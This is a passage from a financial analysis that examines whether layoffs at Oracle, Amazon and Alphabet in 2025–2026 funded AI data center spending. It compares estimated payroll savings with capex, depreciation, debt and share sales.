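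GDN Online's "partly" is therefore a fair summary. CXM's headline claims more than Oracle did, because neither passage indicates whether AI accounted for 1,000 of the lost jobs or 15,000. The filing also doesn't establish whether AI tools took over the work.

Neither passage mentions paying for data centers. Oracle came closest in management's discussion of the year's results, where it said most of the restructuring supported its emphasis on cloud products. It also said that investments in other "resources and geographies", including its cloud infrastructure, had offset some of the savings. So Oracle acknowledged moving money from the jobs it cut toward its cloud business. But "resources" can mean people as well as servers, so some of the money may have paid for new employees elsewhere.

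Before the layoffs, Bloomberg (2026) reported that Oracle planned cuts across several divisions, some aimed at roles it expected to need less because of AI. Bloomberg also described the cuts as part of a wider effort by technology companies to offset the cost of AI. Fortune's summary of the same report emphasized Oracle's shift from selling software licenses to renting out computing. Bloomberg also reported a hiring freeze in the cloud unit. The freeze favors the cost explanation, since a company that only wanted to move staff into its growing business would have kept hiring there.

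### The TD Cowen estimate

The investment bank TD Cowen estimated that cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs at Oracle would free $8 billion to $10 billion. This estimate did the most to spread the idea that layoffs were paying for data centers. The Next Web used it in March to describe the layoffs then under way, and wrote in its headline that Oracle was cutting jobs "to pay for AI data centres".

Capacity (2026) had reported the estimate two months earlier, on February 2, and it described something that had not happened. TD Cowen had calculated that the OpenAI contract could require $156 billion of capital spending and was considering how Oracle might fund it. The options included cutting jobs and selling Cerner, the health records business that Oracle had acquired.

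Oracle found other money almost immediately. On the day of Capacity's report, the company signed an agreement that allowed it to sell up to $20 billion of new shares. In February it also raised $5 billion, on the 5th, from preferred stock that will convert into ordinary shares, and borrowed $25 billion by issuing notes. By the March layoffs, Oracle had already raised three times TD Cowen's highest estimate of the cash job cuts could free in a year.

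The estimate also seems too high. If 20,000 cuts save $8 billion and 30,000 save $10 billion, each job costs between $333,000 and $400,000 a year. That range is reasonable for Meta, but Oracle reported that its median employee earned $94,740. At that rate, 21,000 jobs cost about $2.0 billion a year.

Using median pay probably underestimates the saving. Some employees earn far more than the median, so average pay should be higher. Employers also pay for benefits and payroll taxes. And severance of $86,000 per person would be almost a full year's pay for a median employee, which suggests that the people who left were somewhat better paid.

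Oracle's accounts give an approximate upper limit on the average cost of an employee. In fiscal 2026 the company spent about $24.5 billion, including stock pay, on sales and marketing, research and development, services and administration. These departments employed 113,000 people at the end of the year and more at the start, so they spent roughly $200,000 per employee. The average employee must cost less than that, because the $24.5 billion also covers advertising, outside contractors, offices and computers. At $200,000 each, 21,000 jobs would cost $4.2 billion a year.

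| | At median pay | At the approximate upper limit | TD Cowen's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs cut | 21,000 | 21,000 | 20,000–30,000 |
| Yearly cost per job | $94,740 | about $200,000 | $333,000–400,000 |
| Annual payroll saving | $2.0 billion | $4.2 billion | $8–10 billion |
| Share of fiscal 2026 capex | 4% | 8% | 14–18% |
| Share of the $23.7 billion cash shortfall | 8% | 18% | 34–42% |

TD Cowen may have assumed that the cuts would fall on highly paid American engineers, or may have counted savings beyond pay. The first assumption would not fit the layoffs, which included workers in India and Mexico and affected many parts of the company. About 42% of the restructuring charges related to staff outside Oracle's three operating businesses, mainly in research and administration. Research and administration make up 38% of the remaining workforce, so the cuts do not seem to have fallen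 especially heavily on highly paid engineers.

TD Cowen also expressed its estimate as free cash flow. That amount is harder to reach because Oracle paid its employees $4.8 billion in stock rather than cash in fiscal 2026.

Even the lower estimates are for a full year of savings, before severance costs. In fiscal 2026, the layoffs probably freed up no cash for capital spending. If half of the 21,000 people left in the middle of the fiscal year and the other half at the end of March, Oracle would have saved about $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion in pay by the end of the year. It paid $1.3 billion in cash for restructuring that year, so the layoffs roughly broke even at best. Capital spending was $55.7 billion.

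### Where the money came from

Most of the new money came from lenders in fiscal 2026, and from shareholders and customers in the following quarter. In the table, operating cash flow excludes the large advance payments that some customers made for AI equipment, which are listed in a separate row.

| | Fiscal 2026 | June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow without large customer prepayments | $27.4 billion | $11.7 billion |
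| Large customer prepayments | $4.6 billion | $11.4 billion |
| New senior notes | $42.7 billion | none |
| New shares and preferred stock | $5.0 billion | $19.9 billion |
| Short-term financing for equipment | $3.3 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| Capex | $55.7 billion | $28.5 billion |

Oracle borrowed and raised far more in fiscal 2026 than it needed to cover that year's shortfall. Its cash and marketable securities grew from $11.2 billion to $31.9 billion. It also received $4.3 billion for its stake in Ampere, a chip designer that the Japanese investment group SoftBank bought in November 2025. The sale raised about as much as the upper estimate of a year's savings from the 21,000 job cuts.

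Oracle had almost ended share buybacks, spending less than $0.1 billion on them, but it still paid $5.8 billion in dividends, $1.0 billion more than the year before. Cutting the dividend by about a third would have freed as much cash as the eliminated jobs cost at median pay. A company that had run out of alternatives would have considered this, even though investors would probably have taken it as a sign of distress and Oracle's shares had already fallen 25% in 2026 by the time of the layoffs.

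Oracle's loan terms did not force the cuts either. Its main credit line requires earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization to be at least three times net interest. A simple calculation from the fiscal 2026 accounts gives a ratio of nearly eight. Oracle had not drawn on that credit line by the end of May.

However, the payroll saving from the layoffs could cover most or all of the interest on the notes Oracle issued in fiscal 2026. Those notes have a face value of $43 billion and carry interest of about $2.4 billion a year, while the estimated saving is $2.0 billion to $4.2 billion a year. The saving would do little to repay the principal. Oracle's managers might have made this calculation if they were cutting jobs in order to borrow more, but no executive has described the decision that way.

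Customers also covered part of the cost. In June, Oracle (2026) said that most of the recent growth in its contracts came from AI customers who either paid in advance for their graphics processors (GPUs), the main chips used for AI, or bought the chips themselves and supplied them to Oracle. The prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large contracts came to $75 billion.

With a prepayment, Oracle uses the customer's money to buy the chips and later has to provide computing that the customer has already paid for. When a customer supplies its own chips, Oracle has to provide only the data center, power and networking. Either way, Oracle needs to raise much less capital than one would expect from the size of its contracts.

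Oracle announced in June that it expected to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders in fiscal 2027, with no more new debt in calendar 2026. Half of this was to come from an at-the-market share sale agreed in February, in which a company sells new shares gradually on the stock exchange at the current price. Oracle had sold none of these shares by the end of May, but Oracle (2026) reported in September that it had sold all $20 billion by the end of August. The sale reduced existing shareholders' percentage ownership and raised in three months what the job cuts would take five to ten years to save.

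### Net and gross capex

Prepayments have also made Oracle's spending forecasts harder to compare with other companies'. Oracle's capex guidance for fiscal 2027 is about $70 billion net and up to $95 billion gross. Gross capex, the amount Oracle pays for buildings and equipment, is the figure to compare with Meta's or Amazon's. Net capex subtracts customer prepayments for hardware and adjusts for short-term financing of equipment purchases, so it is closer to the amount Oracle must get from its other business, its reserves or investors.

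Oracle's capex in fiscal 2026 was $55.7 billion gross and $47.7 billion net. In March, Oracle (2026) expected $50 billion for the year, so it exceeded its forecast on the gross measure but not on the net one. The gross overrun of $5.7 billion is larger than even the higher estimate of what the job cuts save annually.

The gap widened sharply in the next quarter, when gross capex was $28.5 billion and net capex was $18.0 billion. At that gross rate, Oracle would spend $114 billion over the full year. To stay within its gross guidance, it has to slow to an average of about $22 billion a quarter for the remaining three quarters.

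Both measures leave out a large part of the cost of expansion. Oracle leases nearly all of its 181 data center locations, and most of the rent counts as a running cost rather than capex. It has also signed leases that have not yet begun and are not on its balance sheet. Chips that customers buy and supply should not appear in either measure, because Oracle doesn't pay for them.

The net figure is useful for judging how much Oracle must borrow, but it is a poor guide to future profits because Oracle still has to depreciate equipment it bought with a customer's prepayment.

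### Staff costs against interest and depreciation

From June to August 2026, the first full quarter after the March layoffs, costs fell in the departments where pay makes up most of the spending, but interest and depreciation rose by about six times that amount.

| Expense, June–August | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and marketing | $2.06 billion | $1.81 billion | −$0.25 billion |
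| Research and development | $2.49 billion | $2.40 billion | −$0.09 billion |
| Services | $1.10 billion | $1.05 billion | −$0.05 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.38 billion | $0.38 billion | none |
| **Total of these departments** | **$6.03 billion** | **$5.64 billion** | **−$0.39 billion** |
| Depreciation | $1.35 billion | $3.16 billion | +$1.81 billion |
| Interest | $0.92 billion | $1.43 billion | +$0.51 billion |

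The reduction in these four departments was about three quarters as large as the increase in interest and about a fifth as large as the increase in depreciation.

A reduction of $0.39 billion a quarter comes to about $1.6 billion a year, which is less than a fifth of TD Cowen's lower figure and fairly close to the $2.0 billion estimate at median pay. The full saving is probably somewhat higher, because pay rises and new hiring would hide some of it, and because the figure leaves out about 26,000 employees in the cloud and software business, whose pay Oracle reports together with the cost of running its data centers. But the saving would have to be several times higher to support TD Cowen's estimate.

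Oracle's stock pay was $1.1 billion in both quarters, although the company had far fewer employees in the second. Like Meta, Oracle appears to have been giving more stock to each person who stayed. Employee-related costs in research and development also rose by $234 million in fiscal 2026, despite the layoffs.

The effect on profit was larger than these comparisons suggest. Oracle's preferred measure of operating profit excludes stock pay, restructuring charges and the amortization of acquired assets. By that measure, its operating margin rose from 41.8% to 42.1%, even though the cost of its cloud and software business increased 77%. The four departments cost $0.42 billion less on the same basis. If their costs had stayed level, the margin would have fallen to about 40%.

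This better supports the view that Oracle cut jobs to protect its profit margin than the view that it did so to raise cash. Oracle gave the first view some support in June, when it attributed the previous quarter's higher adjusted operating profit to revenue growth and "operating efficiency actions taken during the quarter". The phrase almost certainly refers to the March layoffs, which took place in that quarter.

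The savings also help Oracle reach its September forecast of $8.10 in adjusted earnings per share for fiscal 2027. Saving $0.42 billion a quarter would add roughly 46 cents per share over a year, after tax at Oracle's adjusted rate of about 17%, or almost 6% of the forecast. The share sale reduces earnings per share because it divides the same profit among more shares. Oracle's average share count, including shares it may still have to issue, was 3% higher in the quarter than a year earlier and did not yet reflect the whole sale.

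The savings will cover a shrinking share of the cost as more data centers open. At the end of May, Oracle had $40.0 billion of equipment and construction that it had not yet begun to depreciate. If all of it lasted six years, as Oracle expects its servers and networking equipment to, it would add about $6.7 billion a year to depreciation. That is more than even the upper estimate of the annual cost of the 21,000 lost jobs. Some of the total is construction, which will depreciate more slowly, but by the end of August Oracle's property and equipment had grown by another $28 billion.

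## Amazon: large cuts that the company says were not about AI or money

Amazon announced more job cuts than Meta or Oracle and had higher capital spending, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the first large round of cuts was "not really financially driven" and had little to do with AI at that point. Meta's executives, by contrast, openly linked the company's layoffs to AI spending, and Oracle acknowledged moving some of its savings toward its cloud business.

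### The rounds of cuts

Nearly all the cuts came in two rounds three months apart.

| Announced | Corporate roles cut | Areas named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 14,000 | logistics, payments, video games, cloud |
| January 2026 | about 16,000 | none |
| October 2026 | fewer than 1,000 | mainly the stores division |
| December 2026 | fewer than 1,000 | books, Kindle, Amazon Business, human resources |

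Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 14,000 Jobs as Jassy Looks to Ease Bureaucracy* (2025) attributes the areas listed for the first round to people familiar with the matter. In January, Amazon declined to say how many of the 16,000 roles were in retail, Retail Dive reported.

Amazon confirmed both later rounds without giving totals. *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported that the October cuts reached staff in the United States, India and the United Kingdom. *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) reported that those affected included staff in customer service, support for outside sellers and retail engineering. A November notice of about 95 job cuts in Washington state was part of the October round, so adding it to the total would count those jobs twice. The upper limit for December is a Reuters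 figure repeated in EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026). Amazon told KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, that these cuts affected a "relatively small number of roles".

The two large rounds were probably one program. According to TechRound, Reuters reported at the time of the first round that the total could reach 30,000, which is exactly what the two rounds add up to. Beth Galetti, the senior vice president in charge of human resources, wrote in January that some teams had finished reorganizing in October and others had not finished until January.

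The severance charges also suggest that the October and January rounds were one program. Amazon booked $1.8 billion for the third quarter of 2025, according to Techzine's *Amazon CEO says mass layoffs weren’t to cut costs*, and $730 million for the fourth. If each charge had covered only the round that followed it, severance would have been about $129,000 per role in October and $46,000 in January. Differences in pay or location could explain some of that gap, but the first charge more likely included part of the January round. Amazon would then have decided on many of the 30,000 cuts by October 2025, before it announced its 2026 capex plans.

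All 30,000 roles are corporate jobs. Amazon had about 350,000 corporate employees in October 2025, out of a total workforce of about 1.56 million, according to Fortune (2025). Most of the rest work in warehouses and the delivery network. The cuts therefore amount to almost 9% of corporate staff but less than 2% of all employees.

Amazon's reported headcount is almost no help in measuring the layoffs. It rose from 1,578,000 in September 2025 to 1,595,000 in June 2026 because hiring elsewhere in the company outweighed the corporate cuts.

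### What Amazon said each time

Jassy began his campaign against bureaucracy more than a year before the first large round of layoffs. In September 2024 he sent employees a note about whether Amazon had the right organizational structure, and Retail Dive later linked that note to the layoffs.

On June 17, 2025, Amazon CEO Andy Jassy told employees that because of AI, the company would need fewer people for some existing jobs and more for other kinds. Over the next few years, he wrote, "we expect that this will reduce our total corporate workforce" (extracts in Fortune, 2025). He did not say how many jobs would be cut.

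Galetti announced the first 14,000 cuts in a memo that Amazon published on October 28. She presented them as a continuation of the work Jassy had begun in 2024, and listed three aims: less bureaucracy, fewer layers of management, and "shifting resources to ensure we're investing in our biggest bets". She wrote that Amazon was cutting jobs even though it was doing well because AI allowed companies to innovate much faster than before, and Amazon had to be leaner to keep up.

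Two days later, Jassy told analysts on a call that the decision was "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*). "It's culture," he said. He explained that years of fast growth had added layers of management, which slowed decisions and weakened the sense of ownership among the people doing the work.

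Galetti's memo about the next 16,000 job cuts (Amazon, 2026) contained the same language about layers, ownership and bureaucracy, and mentioned neither AI nor the company's finances. Galetti wrote that Amazon had no plan to announce broad reductions every few months, though each team would continue to make adjustments.

Amazon gave an even vaguer explanation for the December 2026 round. A spokesperson, Brad Glasser, said the company had adjusted some teams because "this structure will better enable us to deliver on our priorities".

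### Whether the explanations fit together

Amazon's statements about AI are more consistent than the headlines suggested. In June 2025 Jassy made a forecast about the next few years, and in October he described one decision, with the qualification "not right now at least". Galetti's memo from the same week doesn't contradict him either, because she treated AI as a reason to move faster and did not claim that software had taken over the work of 14,000 people.

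Still, a manager who expects to need fewer people in three years has a reason to start cutting early. Leaving a post empty is also cheaper than filling it and dismissing the new employee later. Jassy's forecast could have influenced how many roles Amazon removed even if AI was not yet doing any of those jobs.

Jassy's denial that the cuts were about money is harder to reconcile with Galetti's memo. Moving resources from some parts of a company to its biggest bets is a financial decision, and by late 2025 AI infrastructure was by far Amazon's biggest bet. The two statements are compatible if Jassy meant only that Amazon was not short of money. Galetti may also have meant people when she wrote "resources", since she said Amazon would cut jobs in some areas and hire in others.

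TechRound's summary of the Reuters report gives a simpler explanation, that Amazon was cutting costs and correcting for hiring too many people during the pandemic. In February, only weeks after the January layoffs, Amazon's chief financial officer, Brian Olsavsky, talked about protecting the AWS margin. He did not mention the layoffs, but his remark also shows that Amazon was managing costs with AI spending in mind.

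Galetti's assurance about future rounds has held in the narrow sense that neither the October nor the December 2026 cuts were a "broad reduction" like the first two. Both were small and confined to certain businesses, though the stores division had cuts in both months.

### Capex guidance and cash flow

On February 5, 2026, Amazon (2026) forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, up from $128 billion in 2025. It kept that forecast in April and raised it to about $220 billion on July 30. The total also covers robots, satellites and other equipment. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Jassy repeated the higher forecast on October 29. He expected Amazon to spend significantly more in 2027.

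Amazon may spend even more than $220 billion this year. It spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter, bringing its nine-month total to about $172 billion. To finish the year at $220 billion, it would have to slow to about $48 billion in the fourth quarter. That is possible, because the third-quarter figure probably included late payments for earlier deliveries. Amazon's unpaid bills for property and equipment had grown by $20.6 billion in the first half of the year.

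Amazon reports its cash flow over rolling twelve-month periods, which smooths out the effect of the holiday season. The table shows capex after subtracting equipment sales and incentives.

| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $112.7 billion | $65.0 billion | $47.7 billion | Jassy's note on structure |
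| September 2025 | $130.7 billion | $115.9 billion | $14.8 billion | first 14,000 cuts |
| December 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion | next 16,000 cuts |
| March 2026 | $148.5 billion | $147.3 billion | $1.2 billion | |
| June 2026 | $161.4 billion | $169.0 billion | −$7.6 billion | guidance raised to $220 billion |
| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion | cuts in the stores division |

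Amazon's operating cash flow grew by almost half in two years, so the business was not weakening. Free cash flow fell because capital spending more than tripled. In the third quarter of 2026, capital spending exceeded operating cash flow by about $33 billion.

Amazon borrowed to cover the difference. In the first half of 2026, it raised $67.0 billion of new long-term debt, and the long-term debt on its balance sheet almost doubled, from $65.6 billion to $128.9 billion (Amazon, 2026). Only part of the new debt went toward data centers. Free cash flow fell short by about $25 billion in those six months, while Amazon spent $39.8 billion on acquisitions, stakes in private companies and similar investments.

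Amazon held $123.0 billion in cash and marketable securities in both December and June. If it had wanted to save cash for data centers, it could have saved far more by investing less in other companies than by laying people off. But it couldn't suspend payouts to shareholders, the option Meta used first, because it was paying no dividend and buying back no shares.

### The payroll saving from 30,000 jobs

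Amazon does not publish what a corporate employee costs, and a companywide average would mostly reflect warehouse wages. Any estimate therefore has to combine Amazon's figures with those of other companies.

One way to estimate the annual cost of an Amazon corporate job is to start from the $400,000 assumed for each Meta job, of which about $141,000 was salary and benefits and the rest was stock. Amazon pays much less in stock. Its share-based pay in 2025 was $19.5 billion, or at most $56,000 for each of its 350,000 corporate employees. Adding that to Meta's $141,000 gives just under $200,000.

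Severance charges give a rough check on the yearly cost of an Amazon job. Amazon's two charges total $2.5 billion, or about $84,000 for each of the 30,000 roles, compared with roughly $150,000 per role at Meta. If both companies paid the same fraction of a year's pay in severance, an Amazon job would cost about $225,000 a year.

Both methods assume that Amazon resembles Meta in ways nobody outside the company can confirm. The true figure could be well above $200,000 if the cuts fell mainly on managers and engineers in the United States, so the table also includes the $400,000 used for Meta.

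| | At $200,000 per job | At $400,000 per job |
|---|---|---|
| Annual payroll saving | $6.0 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Share of $220 billion capex | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Share of the $20 billion increase in guidance in July | 30% | 60% |
| Share of the rise in yearly depreciation and amortization | 36% | 72% |

Even on the higher estimate, the payroll saving covers only a small part of one year's capex. The July increase in guidance alone was larger than the saving from both rounds. Amazon's income tax payments also fell by nearly as much as the lower estimate of the payroll saving, from $11.8 billion in the twelve months to June 2025 to $6.6 billion in the twelve months to June 2026. That $5.2 billion reduction is already included in operating cash flow.

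The cash saving in 2026 is much smaller than the annual figure. Amazon gave most affected employees 90 days to look for another job inside the company. If those in the first round left at the end of January and those in the second at the end of April, Amazon would save about $3.3 billion in salaries and benefits during the year. After the $2.5 billion of severance, about $0.8 billion would remain, which is less than 0.4% of capex. The saving would be smaller still if some of these employees found other roles at Amazon.

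As at Meta and Oracle, the comparison with depreciation is more favorable to the funding claim. Depreciation and amortization rose by $16.6 billion, from $58.6 billion in the twelve months to June 2025 to $75.2 billion a year later. Cutting 30,000 jobs would offset the whole increase only if each job cost about $555,000 a year, which is implausible for a corporate workforce spread across many countries. But offsetting a third of the increase is still meaningful. The layoffs may have offset a larger share of the data center costs, because Amazon's figure also includes charges for video content and leased property.

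Accounting choices also affect this comparison. Amazon changed how it estimates the useful lives of its servers and networking equipment, which added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025. That increase equals nearly a quarter of the lower payroll estimate, but it involved no cash spending.

### The effect on the profit margin

Amazon (2026) reported an operating margin of 13.9% for the third quarter of 2026, the highest in its history. A year earlier, the margin was 9.7%, or about 12.1% without the severance charge and a $2.5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission.

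At $200,000 per job, the layoffs save Amazon $1.5 billion a quarter. Without that saving, its margin would have been about 13.2%, or 12.4% if the saving were $400,000 per job. Both figures are higher than the previous year's adjusted margin.

Amazon's managers had good reason to look for savings in October 2025. The AWS margin had fallen from 39.5% in the first quarter of that year to 34.6% in the third, partly because of severance, and depreciation was rising quickly. They could not have known that the margin would recover to nearly 39% by the third quarter of 2026, mostly because AWS grew faster.

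### Evidence for and against the funding claim

The timing fits the claim that job cuts helped pay for data centers. Amazon's free cash flow fell by more than two thirds in the year before the first round of cuts. The salaries and benefits of 30,000 people, about $4.2 billion a year, equaled more than a quarter of what remained, so cutting them would have looked useful to someone preparing the 2026 budget. A year later, that $4.2 billion was only a tenth of the shortfall.

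But Amazon had plenty of free cash flow when Jassy began his push to remove management layers. In the year to September 2024 the company had $47.7 billion left after capex, and the two largest increases in spending were still to come. The need to pay for those increases is unlikely to have prompted his note, but it could have affected the size of the layoffs a year later, since removing layers does not by itself require 30,000 dismissals.

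Jassy's denial deserves some weight because investors usually like to hear that a company is saving money, and he gave up an easy way to please them. But employees and politicians were also listening, and "culture" may have sounded better to them than cutting jobs to pay for chips. He also spoke only about the October announcement, and Galetti did not repeat the denial in January.

Amazon's access to money is stronger evidence than anything its executives said against the claim that it needed the layoffs to pay for AI. It borrowed $67 billion in six months, more than eleven times the lower estimate of the annual payroll saving, and kept its reserves intact. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Jassy told investors in October 2026 that Amazon could fund its AI program. Without the layoffs, Amazon would almost certainly have built the same data centers and borrowed slightly more.

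Amazon may still have cut jobs partly to limit the effect of depreciation on profit. Olsavsky's comments and the size of the saving support this weaker claim. Jassy's denial counts against it, but his phrase "not really financially driven" does not rule out money as a secondary reason.

### What Amazon has not disclosed

A breakdown of the 30,000 jobs by level would be the best test of Jassy's explanation. If Amazon was removing layers of management, managers should make up an unusually large share of the people who left. Amazon did not give that share in its announcements.

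In a small round of layoffs in August 2026, Amazon cut 121 jobs in Washington state, including 49 at one building in Bellevue. Those 49 ranged from entry-level software engineers to senior software managers and a vice president in the legal department, according to *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs* (Schlosser, 2026). The cuts at that building were not limited to managers, but 49 people are too few to draw much of a conclusion about the earlier rounds.

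In December 2025 Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Amazon asking for the missing information, including the reasons for the cuts and the number of jobs cut by business unit, job category and state (Senator Gallego's office, 2025). He also asked how far AI, other automation and moving work abroad had contributed to the cuts, and which functions they had replaced.

Answers to those questions would help separate the AI explanation from the management one, but they would not show whether Amazon needed the money. To determine that, outsiders would need to know how Amazon's managers set the 2026 budgets for staff and capital spending, and whether raising one led them to lower the other.

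## Google: similar spending without a mass layoff

Alphabet planned almost as much capital spending in 2026 as Amazon, and far more than Meta or Oracle. Yet it appears to have made no company-wide layoff that year. News coverage up to early December describes cuts in individual teams, mainly in Google's cloud division. If that is right, Google is a rough test of whether spending on this scale forces a company to cut jobs.

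### Smaller cuts and voluntary exits

Google's last mass layoff was in early 2023, when it dismissed about 12,000 people, around 6% of its workforce, according to People Matters' *Google layoffs hit India*. Since then it has mostly cut jobs more slowly and in smaller numbers. In 2025 it offered employees a voluntary exit program for the first time and removed some layers of management. It also cut about 200 jobs in its sales and partnerships division, according to Outlook Business' *Google Lays Off About 200 Employees, Calls It a 'Small' Adjustment*.

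Google's most widely reported cuts of 2026 came in late May and early June and affected several cloud teams, including the cybersecurity business Mandiant and the Threat Intelligence Group. *Google Is Quietly Laying Off Employees From Its Cloud Division* (Kanchwala, 2026) described the cuts as a way to offset AI spending. The number of jobs cut was unclear.

The evidence doesn't fully support that description. Business Insider, which broke the story, attributed the AI explanation to one unnamed person, who said Google had given it in one instance. The explanation was that Google needed to reinvest in growth areas such as AI, which could equally mean hiring engineers or buying servers. A Google spokesperson quoted by Business Today (2026) said only that the company regularly reviewed its structure to meet customers' changing demands, and did not mention AI or costs.

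In November, Google denied a rumor of mass layoffs at Google Cloud in India and said the cuts involved about 30 jobs, according to IANS's *Google Cloud denies reports of large-scale layoffs in India* (2026). The rumor started with an online post by someone who claimed to work for Google in Bengaluru and said managers were telling staff to resign or face dismissal. Google attributed the cuts to a "re-prioritisation of work", according to Prokerala's copy of the IANS story (2026). It called the rumors "totally inaccurate" but did not directly address the claim about forced resignations.

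A layoff of many thousands would be hard to hide, but dozens of small ones could add up to a large number without anyone publishing a total. Alphabet (2025) reported 190,167 employees at the end of September 2025, 8,898 more than a year earlier, so the voluntary exits and small cuts of that period did not shrink the company. This headcount does not settle the matter, because it predates 2026.

Headcount for 2026 is also a poor measure of layoffs because whole businesses joined and left. On Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said the health company Verily had left the group's accounts after raising outside money. The security company Wiz joined in March, and Alphabet expected its internet provider, GFiber, to leave in the fourth quarter. Ashkenazi also repeated her February plan to keep hiring in AI and cloud computing. That plan seems inconsistent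 with a large reduction in staff, though a company can hire in some areas while cutting in others.

### Capex and cash flow

Alphabet raised its capex guidance twice during the year.

| Date | Capex guidance for 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| February 4 | $175–185 billion | first forecast |
| April 29 | $180–190 billion | added investment related to the acquisition of Intersect, a data center and energy developer |
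| July 22 | $195–205 billion | raised with the second-quarter results |
| October 28 | $195–205 billion | unchanged |

The midpoint of Alphabet's capital spending forecast rose by $20 billion in under six months, to $200 billion. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) reported that Alphabet raised the forecast in July, and *Alphabet财报* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the range that it kept in October. Alphabet expected to spend about $300 billion in 2027, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

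Free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter.

| | 2025, full year | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $164.7 billion | $45.8 billion | $39.0 billion | $42.3 billion |
| Capex | $91.4 billion | $35.7 billion | $44.9 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Free cash flow | $73.3 billion | $10.1 billion | −$5.9 billion | −$9.1 billion |

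Inventory spending, along with capex, pushed Alphabet's free cash flow below zero. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, found that Alphabet put $11.0 billion into inventory in the first nine months of the year. Much of this was probably for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and had begun selling to customers as complete systems. Free cash flow over those nine months was about minus $4.8 billion, and would have been positive without the extra inventory.

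The fourth quarter was likely to be worse. Alphabet had to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion to finish the year within its guidance. If operating cash flow stayed at its third-quarter level, that spending would exceed it by $21 billion to $31 billion.

### Debt and new shares

Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $46.5 billion at the end of 2025 to $77.5 billion at the end of March. The company generated free cash flow that quarter, and its cash and marketable securities were $126.8 billion at both the start and the end. Most of the borrowed money probably went to acquisitions, since the Wiz and Intersect deals both closed in March. Later borrowing is easier to connect with data centers. Alphabet issued another $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter, and by the end of September its long-term debt was nearly six times what it had been a year earlier.

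Alphabet also raised equity to pay for AI infrastructure. Gerut reports that in June the company announced it had raised $84.8 billion, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway. Rijo counts $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter, some or all of which may be included in the June total. Like Meta, Alphabet had stopped buying back its own stock. It spent $5.5 billion on buybacks in the last quarter of 2025 and nothing in the third quarter of 2026, but it increased its dividend by 5% in April.

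Alphabet's $84.8 billion share sale raised far more than a layoff could have saved. Its share-based pay ran at a yearly rate of about $180,000 per employee in the third quarter, using the September 2025 headcount. Adding the $141,000 of salary and benefits assumed for Meta brings the cost to roughly $320,000 per job. At that rate, the share sale would pay Alphabet's entire workforce for well over a year.

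The table applies the same figure to an imaginary layoff of a tenth of Alphabet's staff, the proportion that Meta cut.

| | Alphabet, imaginary 10% layoff | Meta, actual layoff |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 19,000 | 8,000 |
| Annual payroll saving | $6.1 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Share of 2026 capex | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Share of the rise in quarterly depreciation | 55% | 40% |

The last row compares a $2.8 billion rise in Alphabet's third-quarter depreciation with the rise in Meta's second-quarter depreciation and amortization. To offset its whole increase, Alphabet would have had to cut about 34,000 jobs, or 18% of its workforce.

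The hypothetical layoff would save about $0.7 billion a quarter in salaries and benefits, or only 7% of the third-quarter shortfall, and severance would offset the first few quarters of savings. Ending buybacks frees $5.5 billion in cash a quarter, based on their pace in late 2025.

### Efficiency and depreciation

Alphabet's executives have linked cost control to AI spending, and at least once they included staffing. At a Morgan Stanley conference on March 3, the analyst Brian Nowak asked Ashkenazi how Alphabet was managing its other costs given the coming depreciation. According to Alphabet's transcript (2026), she first discussed the efficiency of data centers and chips, then mentioned the reduction in management layers, the voluntary exit program and the use of AI tools inside the company.

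She called Alphabet's recent depreciation "not a small number to offset". Continuing such efforts would leave "more money to reinvest in the business", though some of the savings might go to profit instead.

This is a milder version of what Meta's executives said seven weeks later. Ashkenazi treated voluntary departures and a smaller number of managers as part of a permanent effort to control costs, and she did not say how much they saved. But she mentioned people leaving the company when an analyst asked about depreciation, so Google did not keep its payroll entirely separate from its AI budget.

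In October 2024, before the 2026 spending plans, Ashkenazi told analysts that Alphabet had begun to rework its costs, including by "optimizing our head count growth" (FXStreet, 2024). The wording suggests slower hiring more than dismissals, and headcount rose by 5% over the following year.

She was less direct about staff on the quarterly calls. In February she gave technical and administrative examples. In April she promised to "push for more efficiency" because of the depreciation "headwind", and cited computing infrastructure, AI coding tools and office space, but did not mention job cuts.

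Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, talked about efficiency mainly in terms of computing. In February he said that Google had cut the unit cost of running its Gemini models by 78% during 2025. In April he said that the main AI responses in Search had become more than 30% cheaper to produce since an upgrade to Gemini 3.

Pichai's answer to an analyst in the February call may help explain why Google felt less need for a layoff. Asked what kept the executives awake at night, he named computing capacity, which was limited by power, land and supply chains. Layoffs would not have eased those limits. By June, money was evidently a concern too, but Alphabet was raising it for AI by selling shares to investors.

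### Could Google simply afford more?

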